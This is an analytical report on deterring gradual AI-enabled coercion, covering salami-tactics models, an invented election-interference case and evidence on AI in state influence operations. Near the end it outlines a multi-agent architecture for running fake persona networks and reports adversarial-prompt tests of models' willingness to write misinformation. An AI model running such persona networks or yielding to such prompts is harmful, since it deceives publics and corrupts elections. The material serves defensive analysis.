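# Deterring gradual AI-enabled coercion when no single step crosses a clear threshold

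## What is gradual AI-enabled coercion, and how is deterrence supposed to work?

Gradual AI-enabled coercion is one state's use of artificial intelligence to pressure or weaken another through a long series of small acts, none grave enough on its own to bring a serious response. These acts can include using software to run social media accounts under false local identities, forging audio and video, and publishing false articles that chatbots pick up and repeat. States have long used disinformation and political interference against rivals they did not want to fight. Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, describes AI as an accelerant for this kind of competition.

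Gradual coercion takes place in the gray zone, the range of hostile state activity that stays below the level that would bring a military response. *Deterring Gray-Zone Warfare* (Mullins, 2026) arranges gray-zone tactics on a scale, with influence campaigns and disinformation at the low, persistent end, cyber intrusion and economic pressure in the middle, and military intimidation at the top. Activity can grow gradually anywhere on that scale. Chinese military flights into Taiwan's air defense identification zone rose from roughly 20 in 2019 to over 3,000 in 2024, and no single flight was an obvious reason for war. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) objects that "gray zone" is too broad a term to give policymakers precise guidance. The objection is fair, since the term covers both a fishing fleet in disputed waters and a fake newspaper, and a government cannot use it to decide which act to answer.

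### An invented case

Suppose a large state wants a smaller neighbor to end an agreement that lets allied warships use its main port. Over two years, the large state takes the following steps.

1. In the first six months its software opens several hundred social media accounts in the names of people who do not exist, and who supposedly live in real towns in the smaller state. The accounts post mostly about football and rents, and now and then about the port.
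2. In the second half of the first year a dozen websites appear that look like local newspapers. Language models write the copy, much of it accurate, and the false accounts share it.
3. An election campaign begins. Forged videos show two candidates who support the port agreement taking bribes.
4. In the last weeks before the vote, the accounts and websites spread wrong polling dates and wrong identification rules in districts where those two candidates are strong.
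5. A weak government takes office amid protests over the result. The large state's ambassador now asks it to end the port agreement, and hints that the unrest could get worse if it refuses.

Nobody dies and no border moves. Until the fifth step the attacker has asked for nothing.

### Punishment, denial and what a threat needs

Freedman, in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021), describes deterrence as A persuading B not to take a particular step by convincing B that the likely losses exceed the gains. A can threaten to harm B after the act, which is deterrence by punishment, or make the act unlikely to succeed, which is deterrence by denial. Let G be what B hopes to gain, p the chance that the act works, C the harm A's response would do to B, and q the chance that A responds. B holds back when p × G is smaller than q × C plus the resources B needs to carry out the act.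 Denial lowers p, while punishment raises q and C. The resources needed are large for an armored division and may be trivial for a few hundred automated accounts.

In the invented case, denial would mean that social media companies catch the false accounts early and that voters already know from the election office when and where to vote. Punishment would mean sanctioning the officials who run the campaign or expelling diplomats. According to Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter in the same volume as Freedman's, most classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. An aggressor can hardly doubt troops already in its path, but it may suspect that the defender will not carry out a punishment that risks escalation. Those studies dealt mainly with armies, so it is uncertain how far their ranking applies to fake newspapers.

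A deterrent threat needs a stated or understood limit that the other side can recognize (commonly called a red line), the means to respond when someone crosses it, and a will to respond that the other side believes in. Mullins calls these communication, capability and credibility. Each depends on the aggressor's perception, and Mazarr stresses that strength alone does not determine that perception. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after convincing itself, against the evidence, that it could win.

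*Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025), a primer from the think tank Defense Priorities, adds that a threat must come with an assurance that restraint will bring safety, a condition hawkish governments tend to forget. The point goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener can also infer that stopping will prevent the shot. This assurance is harder to give when the campaign is covert. If the false accounts in the invented case went silent, the smaller state could not easily tell whether the attacker had complied or merely hidden its work better, and so would not know whether to lift its sanctions.

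Governments sometimes limit their own choices to make their threats more believable. One way is to set up a tripwire, such as a small force or an automatic rule, that makes a response likely once someone crosses a line. Schelling's example is the Allied garrison in Cold War West Berlin. Its roughly 12,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have drawn in the United States.

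### Stopping something that has already begun

Deterring an act is easier than getting someone to reverse it, which Schelling called "compellence". He illustrated the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others from coming through, because they would have to choose to collide. A driver who wants the parked car moved must speed toward it and convince its owner that only the owner can now prevent the crash. A party trying to deter can set up its threat and wait, for years if necessary, but one trying to compel must start an action it can bear to continue, set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough.

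Schelling also noticed that trying to stop harassment, overflights or subversion already under way looks like deterrence but is much like compellence. Even a demand to stop subversion entirely is unclear, because subversion is complex and hard to observe or attribute (that is, to establish who is responsible, and with what confidence). The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a more visible case of the same problem. American warnings had failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and by the time President Kennedy decided to resist, the missiles were arriving and Washington had to make the next move.

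Freedman describes a failure of deterrence that closely fits covert campaigns, in which A knows that B needs deterring but does not realize what B is doing until too late. B may then be the one deterring A from disturbing the new state of affairs. In the invented case, suppose the smaller state's security service connects the accounts with the websites in month ten. Its government can no longer deter the first two steps and would have to compel the attacker to undo them. It can still try to deter the forged videos and the false voting instructions if it foresees them and says in advance how it will respond.

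### Salami tactics

A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to reverse it. Maass cites a count by the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat. The tactic is appealing because, once the change is in place, the former defender has to start the confrontation.

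"Salami tactics" is the usual name for doing this repeatedly in small amounts, and the term comes from Hungary. In the elections of November 1945 the Smallholders' Party won 56 percent of the vote and the Communists 17 percent, but by the middle of 1948 the Communists had control. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi (1952), boasted to a party training course about how they had done it, in *How we took over Hungary*. In March 1946 a demonstration of more than 40,000 workers in Budapest pressed the Smallholders into expelling 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, and Rákosi described the process as cutting the Smallholders' reactionaries out in slices. The Communists also raised their economic demands gradually. They asked first for government control of the banks and only later for nationalization, and they took over industry in four or five phases, because modest opening claims kept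 their opponents from joining forces. TIME's *Hungary*, a report from April 1952, applied the phrase to these growing demands, quoting Rákosi on "thin slice after thin slice", and this is the sense that lasted.

Rákosi's boast deserves some suspicion, because he made it years after the events and the joke was older. Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, reproduces a dictionary entry showing that people in Budapest were already saying in June 1947 that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. The Communists also took the state security service whole, from its first day, rather than in slices, and a Soviet army was in the country, which by Rákosi's own account ruled out an armed revolt. The small steps worked on people who had already lost the means to resist a large one. This differs from a contest between two independent states, and is a reason not to treat Hungary as proof that slicing succeeds by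 itself.

Schelling extended the idea from rival parties inside one country to rival powers. His example is a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and the parent never sees a difference worth a quarrel. Schelling explained that this is possible because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, so every commitment has a threshold of harm below which it does not operate, and usually neither side knows exactly where that threshold is. A state can therefore probe with a small trespass, calling it an accident if it meets resistance and otherwise carrying on and treating it as a precedent. Schelling added that the method can misfire, as it did for the Soviet Union in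 Cuba.

Maass defined the metaphor as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation.

- The two sides are in a lasting rivalry, so each small gain or loss matters for the larger contest.
- One side changes the situation by fait accompli.
- Each change is limited, too minor to justify the cost of reversing it.
- Repetition is possible. The attacker need not have planned every slice, and the term still applies if the defender stops the first one, because it names a policy and not a result.

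Maass also builds a formal model of when such a policy should be worthwhile. Three parts of the definition fit the invented case well, but the second fits badly. Maass's examples of a fait accompli are wider patrol routes, new fortifications and occupied land, all changes a rival can see. A network of false personas stays unseen as long as it works. It is also reversible, since companies can delete the accounts. The change that is hard to undo comes at the vote, because a country cannot easily rerun an election, and the earlier steps prepare for it. Theory based on islands and border fences therefore needs some care when applied to what voters believe.

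### Threats and deception

Coercion, in the strict sense, means using threats or harm to make another state choose what it would not otherwise choose. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, distinguishes coercion from taking or keeping something by force, which requires no bargain. Both deterrence and compellence are forms of coercion. Even professionals sometimes mix up these terms. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military officers, criticizes a draft of American doctrine for confusing compellence with brute force.

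Subversion is the covert use of a state's own institutions, media or people to weaken or redirect it. Rákosi's Communists practiced it when they made the Smallholders expel their own members. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, usually covert or deceptive, to change what a foreign public or its leaders believe or do. A state can use this method for subversion, for coercion or for both in turn. The first four steps of the invented case are an influence operation with a subversive purpose, and only the fifth contains a demand and an implied threat.

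Much of what people call coercion in this field therefore works by deception, without an explicit threat. Plummer argues that persuasion becomes manipulation when a government aims "no longer to convince, but to corner". A government can corner another without communicating with it.

This difference matters a great deal for deterrence. A threat works only if its target understands it, so the state making it has to reveal itself and say what it wants. The defender then knows who is responsible, what they are demanding and when to refuse. Deception works only while its audience does not know who is speaking. The defender struggles to separate deceptive posts from ordinary political argument, and it may have sanctions ready but no confirmed culprit to apply them to. Its will to respond can fade while ministers dispute the evidence. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk,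 Kononova and colleagues, 2026) names continuous activity and difficult attribution as two of the most pressing obstacles to deterring such acts. It favors a "cumulative" approach, in which a defender shapes an adversary's conduct over a long period and does not count one transgression as failure. Unlike an open threat, deception can be spoiled by exposure, so denial may work better against it than punishment.

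Some steps may not be worth trying to deter. Mullins, drawing on work by Lyle Morris and colleagues, thinks that low-level persistent activity is unlikely to disappear and that governments can only manage it, while acts close to open conflict may be deterrable. On that view, the smaller state would tolerate the false accounts and perhaps the websites, and save its threats for something worse. But the forged videos draw their audience from those accounts and websites, and by the fifth step the election is over. The smaller state therefore has to decide at which step to respond and convince the attacker beforehand that it will, even though each step looks too small to justify a response and waiting for better proof makes the damage harder to undo.

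## Why can it be rational to let every small step pass?

It can be rational for a government to let a small hostile act pass, because responding may do more harm than it prevents. An attacker who knows this can keep each act small enough that retaliating isn't worthwhile. In an appendix to *Salami Tactics*, Maass formally models when this happens. In the model, one state decides whether to carry out a fait accompli, and its rival then decides whether to accept the result or retaliate.

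### The two decisions

The attacker has to predict what the defender will do, so it helps to start with the defender. The act has already happened. If the defender accepts it, it loses i, the influence that has just changed hands, and it also expects to lose xR to whatever the attacker does next. If it retaliates, it pays r. With probability v the retaliation works and the defender loses nothing more. Otherwise it loses i + xR anyway. Its expected loss is therefore i + xR if it accepts and r + (1 − v)(i + xR) if it retaliates, and accepting is better when

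r > v(i + xR).

The defender gives in when retaliating would do it more harm than it expects retaliation to prevent. Retaliation can be economic or diplomatic as well as military.

The attacker pays c to act, gains i now and expects further gains of xS. If it is sure the defender will accept, it moves when

i + xS > c.

If the attacker is unsure whether the defender will retaliate, it must also account for punishment, which lowers its payoff by u. If the defender retaliates with probability q, the attacker moves when (1 − vq)(i + xS) > c + qu. This condition has the same form as the basic deterrence calculation. The attacker may move even when it is certain of retaliation (q = 1), if reversal is unlikely and the prize is large enough.

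Maass also merges the two conditions for getting away with a step into a single inequality, r > v(c + xR − xS). This inequality follows from the two conditions but is weaker, because it leaves out i, the size of the step, which the attacker chooses. The original conditions require i to be larger than c − xS and smaller than r/v − xR, whereas the merged inequality requires only that the first limit be below the second. With c = 1, r = 6, v = 0.5 and no future gains or losses on either side, the merged inequality holds easily, since 6 > 0.5. Yet the defender would still resist a step of size 20, because it would give up 6 to save an expected 10.

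### Conditions that favor small steps

Maass lists five conditions that make salami tactics attractive. Each one also gives the attacker something to work on.

1. Retaliation is costly for the defender (r is high). The attacker can raise r by threatening to hit back.
2. Retaliation is unlikely to undo the act (v is low), so the attacker hurries to make each change permanent.
3. The act is cheap (c is low), for instance because sympathetic local people will do most of the work.
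4. The defender does not fear much worse to come (xR is low). The attacker can offer legal excuses or blame third parties, which helps those in the rival government who want to let the matter drop.
5. The attacker expects further gains (xS is high).

The fourth and fifth conditions are hard to meet together because the attacker must intend more than the defender believes it does. Deception therefore matters even when the defender can see the act. Maass thinks that leaders in a long rivalry tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, so an attacker has to work to make its aims look modest, which gets harder the more often and more brazenly it acts.

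Reversing the five conditions suggests what a defender might do, such as preparing ways to retaliate that do less harm to itself. But Vonk and colleagues say deterrence needs to be proportionate, as well as clear and credible. A response in proportion to one small step does the defender little harm, but it may also have little chance of reversing anything, so r and v can fall together and leave the defender no better off.

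### An invented example with ten steps

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker wants something worth 20 to both sides and can take it in ten steps worth 2 each. The defender loses 6 by retaliating, and retaliation works half the time (r = 6, v = 0.5).

If the attacker took all ten steps at once, the defender would expect to save 10 by retaliating, and would do so. If the attacker took one step and wanted nothing more, the defender would expect to save only 1, and would let it pass. Suppose the attacker must give up 1 to take each step. Taking all ten at once would mean giving up 10 for an even chance of keeping 20, so the attacker would only break even on average, and any punishment would make the move a loss. If it took the ten steps separately and nobody resisted, it would have a net gain of 10.

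At the first step, the defender does not know how far the attacker will go. If the attacker will either stop there or take all ten steps, retaliation is worthwhile only when the defender thinks the probability of the other nine steps is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. At later steps there is less left to save, so the defender has to be surer that the remaining steps will follow.

| Step | At stake if the plan continues | Expected saving from retaliation | Probability of the full plan needed to justify retaliation |
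|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | above 56% |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | above 63% |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | above 71% |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | above 83% |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | indifferent even if certain |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | retaliation never pays |

Even a defender that is certain of the whole plan from the start would resist only at steps one to four. It would be indifferent at the fifth step and would give in from the sixth onward, because too little would be left to save.

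A less certain defender may never resist. Suppose a government puts the chance of a full plan at 30 percent after the first step, then at 50, 65 and 80 percent after the next three. Its estimates are moving quickly toward the truth, but each is too low to justify resisting at that step. By the time the government is sure, retaliation is no longer worthwhile. It loses everything even though it never miscalculated by the model's standard.

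### Florida, Georgia and Ukraine

Maass applies the model to two cases, two centuries apart. The first is the United States taking Florida from Spain in pieces in the 1810s. President James Madison sent a single agent, William Wykoff, to encourage an uprising in West Florida in 1810. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the area a month later. In March 1812 another agent, George Mathews, took a border town and Amelia Island with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves "Patriots". Madison disavowed Mathews when Britain protested, but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the territory back. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson marched in with more than 1,000 men and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President James Monroe rebuked Jackson strongly enough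 to convince Spain's negotiator that the general had acted alone. Spain ceded Florida by treaty the next year.

All five conditions were present. Spain's American empire was breaking up, and war with the United States might have finished it, so r was very high. After Jackson's campaign, Spain had only one outpost left from which to reverse American gains. Agents, rebels and frontier militia had cost Washington little. To calm Spanish fears about what would come next, the United States offered a firm boundary with Spanish Mexico and renounced its claim to Texas. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated the treaty and was now president, told the American minister in Mexico to ask about moving the border.

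The second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. In 2008 Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else. In February 2014 soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized the parliament, airports and military bases in Crimea. President Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defense groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops, but later admitted that Russian troops had been involved. The United States ruled out a military response both times because Russia was a nuclear power and neither Georgia nor Ukraine was central to American interests. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models this kind of risk and finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces when a conventional war could accidentally become nuclear. In Maass's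 terms, the danger of nuclear escalation raises r.

Crimea differs from the Georgian case because Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. Maass explains this with the version of the model in which the attacker is sure of retaliation. Russia would secure its naval base at Sevastopol and block Ukraine's path to NATO, and sanctions had little chance of reversing the annexation. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Falling oil prices made the economic damage worse than Putin could have foreseen. Even this heavy punishment did not reverse the annexation, which suggests that defenders cannot count on sanctions alone.

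Maass chose both cases because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate how salami tactics work but cannot show how often they succeed. Spain in the 1810s was also an unusually weak defender. Maass suggests that later research should look at cases where states did not use salami tactics. Altman's nine-to-one comparison of faits accomplis with coercive threats rests on a much wider set of cases, but it covers faits accomplis in general, not long series of small ones. It also compares two ways of making a gain and does not measure how often either fails.

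### When fear makes a small step worth resisting

In the ten-step example, the defender's suspicion was given, but in practice it depends partly on what the attacker has just dared to do. *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (Gurantz and Hirsch, 2017) formally models how fear of an adversary's later demands can make a defender's threat believable, even over something minor.

In the example, suppose one kind of attacker wants only the first step, another wants all ten, and the defender cannot tell them apart. Suppose also that everyone expects the defender to retaliate at once. The attacker with limited aims does not act, because an even chance of keeping something worth 2 does not make up for giving up 1 to take the step and being punished. The ambitious attacker has an even chance of keeping the first step and going on to a net gain of 9 from the rest. That chance is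 worth 5.5, or 4.5 after subtracting the 1 it gives up to act, so it will act if the punishment is below 4.5. Only the ambitious attacker takes the step, so taking it reveals the plan. The defender then expects to save 10 by giving up 6, so it would retaliate, as everyone expected.

Now suppose nobody expects retaliation. Both kinds of attacker take the first step, so the step doesn't help the defender tell them apart. A defender whose suspicion started below 56 percent lets it pass. Each side stands to gain or lose as much as before, but there is no longer a known limit that only a dangerous attacker would cross. A defender can therefore gain a good deal by making such a limit known early, and an attacker can gain by making its first step look like something anyone might do.

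This reasoning can also go wrong in the other direction, because fear of the next step is useful only if it is roughly accurate. Gurantz's *Crisis Bargaining and War Initiation Before a Domestic Audience* found that minor incidents can reveal a great deal about an adversary's intentions under some conditions, but that governments can also bait adversaries into such incidents and so deceive their own public into authorizing a war.

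Often the state that must decide whether to respond is not the one under attack. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model an attacker with two potential victims. Each victim would rather surrender than fight alone, but would rather fight together than surrender. The second victim watches the attack on the first before deciding whether to join the fight. If it knew it was next it would join, and the first victim, expecting help, would resist. So the attacker can take both without a fight only if the second victim thinks the first attack may be about a grievance with the first victim alone. The second victim joins when its estimated chance of being next exceeds the chance that the attacker would beat both victims together plus the cost of fighting as a share of the loss from conquest. If those are 0.3 and 0.2, to take invented values, it joins only when it puts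 its chance of being next above one half.

Che and colleagues conclude that a higher cost of attack can make it easier to divide the victims. A state that attacks despite a high cost, such as breaking a strong norm, presumably had some special reason, so the bystander worries less about being next. When the cost is low, a first attack looks more like the start of a campaign. In the simplest version of the model, the attacker's values for the two victims are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that the bystander is next is (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the cost of attack. With a cost of 0.5, that chance is one third, and the bystander can reasonably stay out. With a cost of 0.1, it is about 82 percent, and staying out no longer makes sense.

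Propaganda also has a clear role in the model. The attacker benefits from messages that present the first attack as exceptional, and early victims benefit from messages that tie it to a wider campaign. In the invented port case, the attacker can easily present its grievance as specific to one neighbor, because the whole dispute concerns one agreement with that neighbor. Allies who want to stay out would find that story convenient, and Che and colleagues show that such wishful thinking makes division even easier.

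### Small steps as a sign that deterrence works

An attacker who wants to avoid war is limited to smaller attacks if the defender would resist a large one. Some scholars therefore see gray-zone conflict as a partial success of deterrence. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) models two possible reasons for limited aggression. New tactics may have made it more effective, or a believable threat of escalation may have stopped challengers from doing anything worse. The two explanations imply different patterns, which the researchers looked for in Russian gray-zone activity since the 1990s. They found that NATO's deterrent threat appears to partly restrain that activity.

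Several of the same researchers described gray-zone actors as "pulling their punches" in an article for E-International Relations, *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022). On their account, Russia uses cyberattacks and election interference where deterrence is stronger, and special operations where it is weaker. A rise in election interference against a NATO member could therefore mean that the alliance's threats are deterring more violent options, even though the interference still harms that member.

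Limited methods may also achieve little. In a Lawfare article about Russia's pressure on Ukraine, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues argued that such methods are often ineffective and that Russia used them because it was relatively weak. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits this view, since a state that was getting what it wanted by small steps would have had little reason to start a large war. But the invasion also fits the view that Moscow learned from the earlier steps to expect weak resistance.

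Being good at limited conflict does not always help a state. Gannon and colleagues found that developing gray-zone capabilities can bring more peace but can also provoke a challenger into war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, reached a similar result for "hassling", his term for using low-level operations to slow a rival's rise. The rising state does not know how good its opponent is at hassling, and improvements in the opponent's capabilities can lead the rising state to respond in ways that leave both worse off. A defender that blocked every small step might therefore face a large one. This cannot happen in Maass's model, because the attacker's only alternative to a fait accompli is to do nothing.

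### Where the model fits badly

Maass's model has one round of play. It represents later events with two guesses, xS and xR, and neither side can wait and learn. Letting the first step pass is even easier to justify when the defender can wait. In the ten-step example, suppose the defender can let the first step pass and retaliate at the second if it comes. A second step would prove that the attacker wants everything, and retaliating then would bring an expected net gain of 3. With that option, the defender should retaliate at the first step only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the attacker wants everything, compared with 5/9 when it had to decide at once. This result depends on the second step being conclusive, which a patient attacker will try to prevent.

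In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian model a small attack that a larger one may follow. They argue that letting the first attack pass can sometimes be a sign of strength, contrary to the common view that it always shows weakness and invites the second. An attacker therefore can't easily tell whether a government that has let a few steps pass is weak.

The model also treats influence as zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Maass notes that when the two sides value a gain differently, the defender may react in ways the attacker did not expect. This seems likely in election interference, where an attacker may want only a friendlier policy on one port, but the targeted country also loses some of its citizens' trust in voting. The defender's loss would then be much larger than the attacker's gain, and the defender would have reason to respond sooner than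 the attacker expects.

The largest gap is still the difference between taking territory and changing beliefs. A forged video may change many votes or none, and perhaps neither government will ever find out which, so any value of i is a guess. The model also assumes that the defender knows an act has occurred and who carried it out.

Whether losses can be reversed also matters. In the ten-step example, retaliation could stop the current step and later ones but could not recover what the defender had already lost. If it could recover everything, even a defender who did not worry about future steps would act at the seventh step, because the accumulated loss would be 14 and half of that, 7, is more than 6. Delay would then make a response more likely. The harm from false accounts is somewhat reversible, unlike an election result.

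### What AI might change

The model helps to sort out claims about AI by asking which quantity each claim is about. What follows are hypotheses.

AI could lower c, the cost of each act, making more acts worth attempting and letting an attacker take smaller steps. In the example, smaller steps would help the attacker only a little. If the attacker cut the same prize into a thousand steps worth 0.02 each, the defender would need to be 60 percent sure of the full plan at the first step, up from 56 percent. Smaller steps would help mainly if the defender learned less about the plan from each one. Che and colleagues give a reason to expect bystanders to learn more, since an attack looks less like an exception and more like part of a campaign when c is low. Their argument is weaker for covert acts because it assumes that the bystander sees the attack and knows who made it.

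AI could also lower v, the chance that a response undoes the damage. If software can replace deleted accounts within hours, deleting them reverses little of the damage. A defender would then lose the main advantage of facing false accounts rather than occupied forts.

A third hypothesis is that AI helps keep xR low by making acts easier to deny. If a defender cannot tell that a set of accounts, a group of websites and a forged video come from the same source, it will judge each one separately, and its suspicion will not rise with each step as it did in the example. However, automated campaigns may have to be large and frequent to achieve anything, and Maass expects frequent acts to reveal an attacker's ambitions.

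None of these changes guarantees that the acts have much effect. If AI makes each act almost free, a campaign that moves hardly any votes may still be worthwhile for an attacker, because i + xS > c can hold when i, xS and c are all tiny. A defender would be right to let such a campaign pass.

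## What has AI changed in influence operations, and how well do they persuade?

AI has made influence operations cheaper to run and easier to multiply, but the evidence that it has made them more persuasive is much weaker. It may have increased the number of operations without increasing the harm each one does. A government deciding whether to respond to a small hostile act needs to know both how many more will follow and how much harm each will do.

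### What operators have done

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes the most detailed public count of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), its term for coordinated and manipulative activity, most of it legal, that threatens political processes. In its fourth threat report, EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents worldwide in 2025. Operators used AI in 147 of them (27 percent), up from 41 the year before. The 2025 incidents involved about 10,500 websites and social media channels. EEAS attributed 29 percent of them to Russia and 6 percent to China. It did not attribute the other 65 percent, although they showed signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks.

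EEAS calls its data a selective sample and does not monitor every region or language. About 88 percent of the content it recorded was on X, partly because most other large platforms restrict access to their data. Analysts may also have looked harder for AI in 2025 than in 2024. But the more than threefold rise probably reflects a real change, since other investigators found the same tools in the same networks.

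Those networks differ in size and method, but EEAS found that most of them failed to interest real people.

| Network | Aligned with | Activity in 2025 | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 | Russia | Five new groups of sites, 453 websites in all; output almost doubled | 5,000 to 4 million views on average; entered real public debate |
| Operation Overload | Russia | More than 700 videos, up to 20 a day | Almost all sharing came from its own accounts |
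| Portal Kombat (the Pravda network) | Russia | About 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites | Reach doubtful |
| RRN and related media brands | Russia | About 15 articles a week, many of them AI-generated | Operators inflated nearly all the engagement |
| Spamouflage | China | AI cartoons and impersonation videos; accounts on more than 50 platforms | Mostly its own accounts |
| Falsos Amigos | China | About a dozen websites that paraphrased state media with AI | Little or no interaction with posts |

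EEAS's judgments of Storm-1516 conflict. In one passage, EEAS says that Storm-1516 and Overload make AI videos that average viewers easily recognize as fake and that get limited engagement. In another, it says Storm-1516 is the only network that draws real engagement. Both could be true if a few successes account for most of the views, a common pattern on social media.

According to EEAS, Chinese operators use AI to make content, hide who runs a network and disguise where articles came from. The Spamouflage network used to attack dissidents with badly edited pictures and now imitates them on video. One fake video showed a dissident accusing the Spanish government and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders of corruption. The operators of Falsos Amigos used AI to generate logos for their websites and to rewrite and translate articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, so that they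 looked like original reporting. A third network, Paperwall, added 108 web domains aimed at 40 new countries in 15 new languages. EEAS found signs of automation in Paperwall but no clear evidence that language models were used for translation, so some of the growth credited to AI may come from older software.

Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), reviewed Chinese and Russian influence operations since 2022. It concluded that both countries' operators had added AI to methods they already used, and that most of the AI-assisted operations had drawn little organic engagement. One exception was a set of long Spanish articles critical of the United States, which China-linked operators wrote with AI and placed in mainstream Latin American news outlets. Hybrid CoE's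 *Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations* (2026), published seven months later, argues instead that AI "structurally alters existing threats". Hanhijärvi stopped collecting data in September 2025 and looked only at propaganda and disinformation, while the later paper also covers breaking into computer systems and choosing targets.

AI companies see another part of the work because operators type requests into their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, includes four cases of covert influence operations. In one, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked for help editing status reports on a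 wider set of operations, from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The resources involved suggest that AI has not made all influence operations inexpensive to run. A refusal may not stop such an operator, since OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the one in the Chinese case did not rely on a single AI model.

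In June OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, which it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In August it banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel, as it reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticizing the United States. Their operators also asked ChatGPT to write code for automating logins and managing interactions on several platforms, and to draft and polish their work reports. Google's threat analysts had described similar back-office uses in January 2025, according to Hanhijärvi, including research on political topics and help with debugging code. The companies can report only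 on the use of their own products, so they would miss an operator's use of a freely downloadable model on private computers.

The most ambitious system on record belongs to GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company with close ties to the government's security apparatus and the military. Leaked company documents, which Hanhijärvi describes from press accounts, indicate that China used GoLaxy's technology to monitor public feeling and create information operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The system collects data on particular social media users, estimates how they feel about an issue and writes content for each of them. It can also converse with them, adapting to their replies. Most of the networks in the table do far less. But a company's internal documents can mix achievements with sales claims, and a description of the system's capabilities doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind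 in Taiwan.

### How an agent-run persona network works

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a paper for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes how several agents could run a network of invented personas. A coordinating program would assign the tasks, and the agents would share a memory of the targets, personas, posts and what has worked so far.

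1. A discovery agent reads public posts and looks for communities that are anxious or distrustful about some subject.
2. A persona agent invents people who would fit in there, each with a backstory and a consistent way of writing.
3. A content agent writes posts and makes images or video to suit each persona.
4. A deployment agent runs the accounts, times the posts and answers real users who object.
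5. An evaluation agent measures which posts spread, and the other agents adjust their work accordingly.

The personas work in groups. One might pose as a concerned insider with technical knowledge and another as a worried parent. A supposed skeptic raises fair objections, the others answer them, and a "former skeptic" says they were persuaded. A stranger reading the thread sees what looks like an open argument that one side has won.

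Such a system removes the labor, bad language and copied text that used to limit these campaigns or give them away. In the invented port case, several hundred accounts chatting about football and rents would once have needed a room full of writers. A model can also write fluently in the target's language. Investigators could often spot older networks because many accounts posted the same sentences, but a model can word a message differently every time.

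Operators have been slow to take advantage of this. EEAS found that AI-written texts often followed near-identical templates across languages. Paperwall's translations were poor, and the Falsos Amigos websites displayed AI prompts and error messages that the operators had forgotten to remove. Most of these operators seem to have used AI to produce more material rather than better material.

Anthropic described a more advanced operation in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator used the company's Claude model to decide when each of more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook should comment, like or share to suit its clients' political aims. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

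Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tested whether eight language models from 2025 would write misinformation. They sent each model adversarial prompts in automated loops, some encoded or in several languages, and counted how often its answers broke the rules against misinformation. Claude 4 Sonnet broke them 5.75 percent of the time and GPT-5 17 percent, compared with 71.25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.25 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A freely available model whose safety training had been removed reached 80 percent. Removing that training made little difference for misinformation, since two unmodified models came within ten points. It mattered much more for other harmful content, where the modified model broke the rules 74.5 percent of the time and no other model exceeded 30.5 percent.

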